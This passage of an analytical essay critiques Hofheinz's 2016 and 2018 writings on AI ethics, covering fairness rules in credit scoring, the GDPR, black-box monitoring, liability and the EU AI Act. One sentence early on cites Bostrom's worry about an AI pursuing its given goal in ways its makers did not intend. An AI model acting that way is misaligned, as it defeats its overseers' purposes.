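Hofheinz opened the 2016 paper with warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had said that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk, who had compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Hofheinz thought such talk was mostly hype. He doubted that the "singularity" was near, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they far surpass all human intelligence. Computers could win at chess and the quiz show Jeopardy, but they did so by running algorithms that people had written. "Machines can't think; they can only calculate", he wrote. He cited Robert Atkinson of ITIF, who had pointed out that nobody calls a bulldozer superhuman just because it can lift more than a person.

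This was a weak reply to the people he was answering. His reading list included *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose main worry was a system that pursues the goal its makers gave it in ways they did not want. Saying that people write the code and choose the goal does not address that worry.

He also told officials to avoid "scare mongering", especially where there was "so little scare to monger". This is best read as a complaint about predictions of doom, because he took the harm from fake news very seriously. Citing a BuzzFeed analysis, he reported that fake news had drawn 8.7 million shares in the last three months of the American election campaign, against 7.4 million for the best-performing stories from 19 major news organisations. He called this a travesty, said social media's algorithms had played a "possibly decisive role" in it and concluded that human editors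 would have to return in some form.

By 2018 he was more worried about misuse. In the brief he warned that "bad guys" would use AI too, and compared it to the atomic bomb, which people had also invented before they knew how to use it. He predicted fake videos that would fool all but the most advanced detection systems, which was a good forecast. He still thought AI was "a long way from a god-like moment" and that people remained in charge.

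He listed things machines could not do, or would find hard, to show how far they still had to go. Most of these examples are now out of date.

| Task | Text | Can AI do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a paper like his | 2016 | Yes |
| Paint a painting | 2016 | Yes, as a digital image |
| Explain why a dropped fork falls | 2018 | Yes, and what gravity is |
| Translate without confusing English "mist" with German *Mist* (dung) | 2018 | Yes |
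| Understand the ideas in his brief | 2018 | Yes, if that means summarising, criticising and applying them |
| Chair a high-level roundtable | 2016 | It can do much of the preparation, but people still chair |
| Manage a government department | 2016 | It can do much of the paperwork, but people still manage |

Writing with AI is now so common that academic journals ask about it. Martin and von Grafenstein declare in their 2026 review that they used no generative AI to write it. The last two rows of the table are partly about authority. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister for public procurement in September 2025, but the prime minister remained responsible for it.

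Hofheinz expected the limits to last because he thought machines lacked the understanding behind humanity's greatest insights. Even the most advanced, he wrote in 2018, only "mimic or ape" language by mapping connections among groups of words. Today's language models also learn from connections among words, on a vastly larger scale, and they can explain gravity and solve hard problems in mathematics. Philosophers still disagree about whether this counts as understanding, but Hofheinz used the lack of understanding to predict what machines would be unable to do, and that prediction failed within a few years.

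In 2016 Hofheinz overstated what AI could do in medicine. He wrote that computers could already diagnose cancer from scans "with much greater precision than a human". At the time, the best systems had roughly matched specialists on a few narrow tests.

In the 2016 paper, Hofheinz also argued that people should keep the final judgment. He wanted judges to use AI to search case law and then rule themselves, and doctors to use its diagnoses and then discuss treatment with the patient. He also cited Facebook, whose algorithms had blocked a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because it broke the rule on nudity. People at the company reversed the decision.

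Better machines remove the easiest argument for this view, though they do not refute it. Hofheinz often defended human judgment by saying that a machine "cannot make a qualitative decision". If a machine makes such decisions more accurately than a judge, letting the judge overrule it will sometimes produce a worse verdict. The better defence is that people can question a judge, appeal against the ruling and hold someone responsible for a mistake. He moved towards that position in 2018, when he argued that the owners and operators of machines should be liable for what the machines do.

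## The 2018 brief: using AI against discrimination

Hofheinz's main argument in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Lisbon Council published in May 2018, was that people choose what an algorithm tries to achieve. In what computer scientists call optimisation, a person sets the goal and the system finds the best way to reach it. If nobody thinks about the goal, the system may repeat the prejudices in its data, but if people tell it to treat groups fairly, he argued, it can make less biased decisions than people do.

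The brief drew on 18 months of roundtables, according to the Lisbon Council's announcement, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Hofheinz thanked 34 participants, including the three Commission officials from the 2016 lunch and Kaja Kallas, then a member of the European Parliament and later prime minister of Estonia.

He gave several examples of people setting goals for AI. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, set it the goal of winning and left it to work out how. Google's voice assistant gave a friendly answer when asked if it liked gay people, because its programmers did not want it to repeat what it might find online. An image search for physicists returned mostly white men until engineers gave more prominence to women such as Marie Curie.

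The examples are less alike than he suggested. In Go, everyone agrees who has won. Somebody wrote the assistant's answer in advance, which nobody can do for every loan application. Fairness has no agreed measure, so someone has to choose one before a machine can optimize for it. Hofheinz knew this and made his argument conditional on society agreeing on "a coherent set of values". He wanted the debate to move from how to regulate AI to what those values should be.

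### The bank loan

His main example was a bank deciding who gets a loan. The bank gives each applicant a credit score, which estimates how likely the person is to repay, and sets a cutoff for approval. Hofheinz thought the cutoff mattered more than the score because it reflects the bank's values. The bank can choose a cutoff to make as many correct decisions as possible, to approve the same share of applicants in every group (demographic parity), or to pursue some combination of the two.

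Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans at a bank that has enough money for 100 loans. In A, 60 would repay and 40 would default. In B, 40 would repay and 60 would default. The bank can only partly distinguish those who would repay from those who would default.

| | Equal opportunity: A | Equal opportunity: B | Demographic parity: A | Demographic parity: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
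| Repayers approved | 45 | 30 | 42 | 32 |
| Defaulters approved | 10 | 15 | 8 | 18 |
| Total loans | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of repayers approved | 75% | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| Share of loans repaid | 82% | 67% | 84% | 64% |

Equal opportunity gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in either group, but group A gets ten more loans. Demographic parity gives both groups the same number of loans, but people who would repay then have a better chance in group B than in group A.

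The term "equal opportunity" comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which Hofheinz cited. The two rules are:

- Demographic parity: P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)
- Equal opportunity: P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

Hofheinz defined equal opportunity incorrectly. He wrote that it would mean that applicants in one group "receive as many loans as applicants in another group". For groups of the same size, that is demographic parity, which he had described correctly just before.

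The mistake matters because Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity to replace demographic parity, which they thought had two serious flaws. Demographic parity would let a bank choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. It would also forbid perfect decisions, since a bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 60 people in A and 40 in B. A policymaker who relied on the brief would therefore ask for the rule that Hardt and colleagues, its main source, rejected.

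Hofheinz was right that profiling can help fight discrimination. Telling a bank to ignore applicants' ethnicity does not work well, because other information often reveals it. The method Hardt and colleagues proposed sets a different cutoff for each group, so the bank has to know which group an applicant belongs to.

### Whether a bank can have both

In a footnote, Hofheinz claimed the same paper proved that a bank could optimise both "loan success" and "gender balance" and get a better result than by pursuing only one. The paper does not support this. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and calculated how much a lender would earn under different rules, with race as the protected characteristic. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. Equalised odds, which is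 stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires the bank to approve the same share of defaulters in each group, earned 80.2 percent.

Every fairness rule therefore cost the lender money. To move from equal opportunity to demographic parity, for example, the invented bank withholds five loans from group A, three of which would have been repaid, and makes five more to group B, only two of which will be. A bank concerned only with repayment would shift loans from B to A.

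Hofheinz could have made a more modest claim that the paper does support. Equal opportunity cost the bank less than a quarter as much as demographic parity, and the cost would fall further if the bank got better at predicting who repays. Without such a rule, a lender has little reason to learn how to predict repayment in a small group, and reliable borrowers in that group suffer for its mistakes. Equal opportunity shifts the cost to the lender, which can reduce it by making better predictions.

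### Fairness rules that conflict

Even a bank that is willing to pay for fairness can't have every kind at once. In the equal-opportunity plan above, the bank makes errors at the same rate in both groups: it approves 75 percent of repayers and 25 percent of defaulters. Yet borrowers repay 82 percent of the loans in A and only 67 percent in B. If *p* is the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of repayers approved and *f* the share of defaulters approved, then

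share of loans repaid = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*t* and *f* are the same in both groups, but *p* is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, so the results must differ. They would match only if no defaulters were approved. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that this conflict affects the tools American courts use to predict reoffending.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions for a fair score. First, a score should mean the same thing in each group, so that, for example, 70 percent of the people given a 70 percent chance of repaying do repay. Second, people who would repay should get the same average score in both groups. Third, so should people who would default. All three conditions can hold only if the groups repay at the same rate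 or the predictions are perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true.

This explains a long argument about COMPAS, an American tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Hofheinz could have known about the problem, since Hardt and colleagues mention the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues in the paper he cited.

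Later research found some ways around the conflict. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk labels could have equal error rates across groups while its scores still meant the same for each group. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal opportunity is compatible with equal repayment rates on loans if the bank accepts unequal treatment of defaulters. In the invented example, the bank would have to approve about 7 of B's 60 defaulters instead of 15, while still approving 30 repayers, which would require much better information about B.

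The conflict may also be milder in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that nearly satisfied several rules at once. And people may change their behaviour in response to a rule, which would shift repayment rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal repayment rates on loans can then both hold, and shows how to construct a suitable rule.

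Where none of these solutions is available, someone still has to choose which definition of fairness to use. Hofheinz wanted the law to define "fairness" better, and these results are a good reason to do so, since a bank can otherwise pick whichever definition makes it look best.

### The GDPR and human judgment

In the brief Hofheinz called the GDPR "visionary", although he had complained in 2016 that Europe's data rules were sometimes too strict. He particularly admired the right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated profiling. He took this to mean that a person always has to be involved, which slightly overstates the rule. A company may automate a decision completely if a contract makes it necessary, a law permits it or the customer explicitly agrees, though the customer can usually still ask for a human review. In December 2023 the EU's top court ruled that producing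 a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

His other example was parole. He wrote that if an algorithm predicts reoffending correctly 80 percent of the time, judges should look for the two cases in ten where it is wrong. But nothing shows which cases those are. A judge who overrules the algorithm on a hunch will also overturn some correct predictions, so human review helps mainly when the judge has information the algorithm lacks.

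### Black boxes

The brief ends with seven recommendations, three of which are hard to object to. Governments should show leadership, with civil society helping to find solutions as well as problems. Companies and the public should pay more attention to what algorithms optimise. Experts should develop technical standards and codes of conduct, such as the ethics standard that the engineers' association IEEE was then drafting. The other four recommendations are more specific and more open to dispute.

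Hofheinz thought trying to open the "black boxes" of algorithms was a "fool's errand", since many programmers did not know how their own systems reached a conclusion. He preferred to set the desired outcome and monitor the results.

Very different systems can produce the same results. Hardt and colleagues compared two kinds of score. One combines an applicant's financial record with a clue to ethnic background, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which affects whether people can repay and also differs between groups. Most people would call the first profiling and have fewer objections to the second. But Hardt and colleagues constructed a case in which the statistics for the two are identical, so no one could tell them apart by testing the results.

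Hofheinz could reply that a regulator needs to know what information a system uses and why, and can learn this without tracing every calculation. The paper partly supports him, because even complete data on the applicants would not settle the matter without assumptions about what causes what. In the brief, he quoted the head of a credit-scoring company, who said a score might take into account whether someone lives by a lake. The company can explain why living by a lake matters without examining the inner workings of a neural network.

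He needed such an answer because he also wrote in the brief that a bank should give a "full explanation" when it refuses a loan. In February 2025 the EU's top court took a similar middle position on the GDPR, ruling that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to someone's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

### Monitoring and liability

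Hofheinz wanted companies to keep statistics on what their algorithms do, much as they keep financial accounts, and to check them every year, every quarter or even in real time. He thought these statistics would give early warning of trouble, as accounts can.

A bank's own records show whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it turned down would have. The invented bank would see its 45 good borrowers in A and 30 in B, but not that there were 60 and 40 in total, so it could not tell whether it was offering equal opportunity. It could also choose to publish only the flattering figures. Requiring more figures would not completely solve this, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that no finite list of criteria can certify that a system is fair.

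Still, financial accounts are useful even though they don't prove that a company is honest. A regulator could require every bank to report the same set of figures. Credit agencies could supply some of the missing information, since many people refused by one bank borrow elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues used such data, which recorded defaults on any account the agency knew about. Banks could also lend to a small random sample of people just below the cutoff and see how many repaid.

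In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day have their own legal status. Hofheinz rejected the idea of making algorithms legally responsible for anything and thought the owners and operators of machines should be liable instead.

This is a sensible rule for a bank that builds its own system, but many buy one. A small bank may be unable to find or repair a flaw in a large supplier's software, and if only the bank is liable, the supplier has less reason to prevent the flaw. Customers also have to prove that the system harmed them, which is harder if nobody may inspect it. Hofheinz could answer that the customer at least knows whom to sue, and that a bank with a good contract can recover its losses from the supplier. But small banks rarely have the bargaining power to get such a contract. An EU directive has since gone further than he did on suppliers.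 It makes producers liable for injury and property damage caused by defective software sold from 9 December 2026, but it does not cover an unfair refusal of a loan.

### Anonymous posting

Hofheinz's last and most radical recommendation was that social media platforms should accept posts, and political advertising in particular, only from people whose identity had "in some ways" been confirmed. He argued that fake videos would soon make the problem of fake news much worse, and that people would behave better if they had to answer for what they posted. He added that "it wouldn't even be that hard", because the EU already had rules for checking identity electronically.

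In 2016 Hofheinz had given the platforms' algorithms a large share of the blame for fake news, but in 2018 he wrote that the algorithms "aren't what's wrong with social media". This view was more favourable to companies such as Google, whose staff had helped him with the brief, though few platforms wanted to check the identity of every user.

Anonymity protects whistleblowers, people hiding from violent partners and critics of governments, and many people spread false stories under their own names. South Korea required large websites to verify their users from 2007. While the law was in force, hackers stole the personal data of some 35 million users from one company. The constitutional court struck the law down in 2012, finding no clear fall in illegal posts.

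In the best version of his proposal, a trusted service would confirm that an account belongs to a real person, who could then post under a pseudonym. Only a court could order the service to reveal the name. This would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts, but it would be less help to a dissident who does not trust the courts.

### The AI Act

Hofheinz wrote the brief almost three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so similarities between them do not show what he thought of the law. He continued to take part in discussions of the subject. The Lisbon Council's *Ethics in Machine-Learning and Artificial-Intelligence Decision Making* lists him at a roundtable on fairness with a Google AI director and several Commission officials. The notice is undated, but one participant worked for Andrus Ansip, who left the Commission in 2019. It records no opinion from Hofheinz on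 AI law.

The AI Act covers his loan example. The European Commission's web page on the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as high-risk. The Commission also explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect, and gives this as a reason for having rules. Hofheinz started from the same fact but concluded that people should stop trying to look inside AI systems.

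The two are close on human oversight. The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). It also gives people a right to an explanation much like the one he wanted from banks. A person harmed by a decision can ask for the main elements of that decision and the role AI played in it (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024).

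According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a website on constitutional law, providers must also keep logs, manage their data properly and deal with foreseeable risks. They must monitor their systems after selling them, but they do not have to publish regular figures on the outcomes, something Hofheinz had proposed.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, moving their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

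A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026. Hofheinz had expected standards to simplify the debate over AI ethics, but in this case waiting for them held up the law.

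Other parts of the Act do apply, including the transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's note *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Among other things, they require providers to mark AI-generated content, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Hofheinz had predicted fake videos and wanted to identify the person posting them, but the EU chose to label the content instead. A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent also took effect in December.

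The 2026 changes moved both towards and away from his ideas. The Commission can no longer impose a standard plan for monitoring high-risk systems and will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027. That gives companies more flexibility but makes their monitoring harder to compare, and comparability was much of the point of his analogy with accounts. But many more companies may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. This fits his argument about profiling, because nobody can check whether a bank treats ethnic groups equally without knowing which group each customer belongs to.

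Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. That is mostly fair for lenders, who will face much the same duties 16 months later. But the wider permission to use sensitive data is a real change, and it could help lenders check their decisions for bias before the high-risk rules apply.
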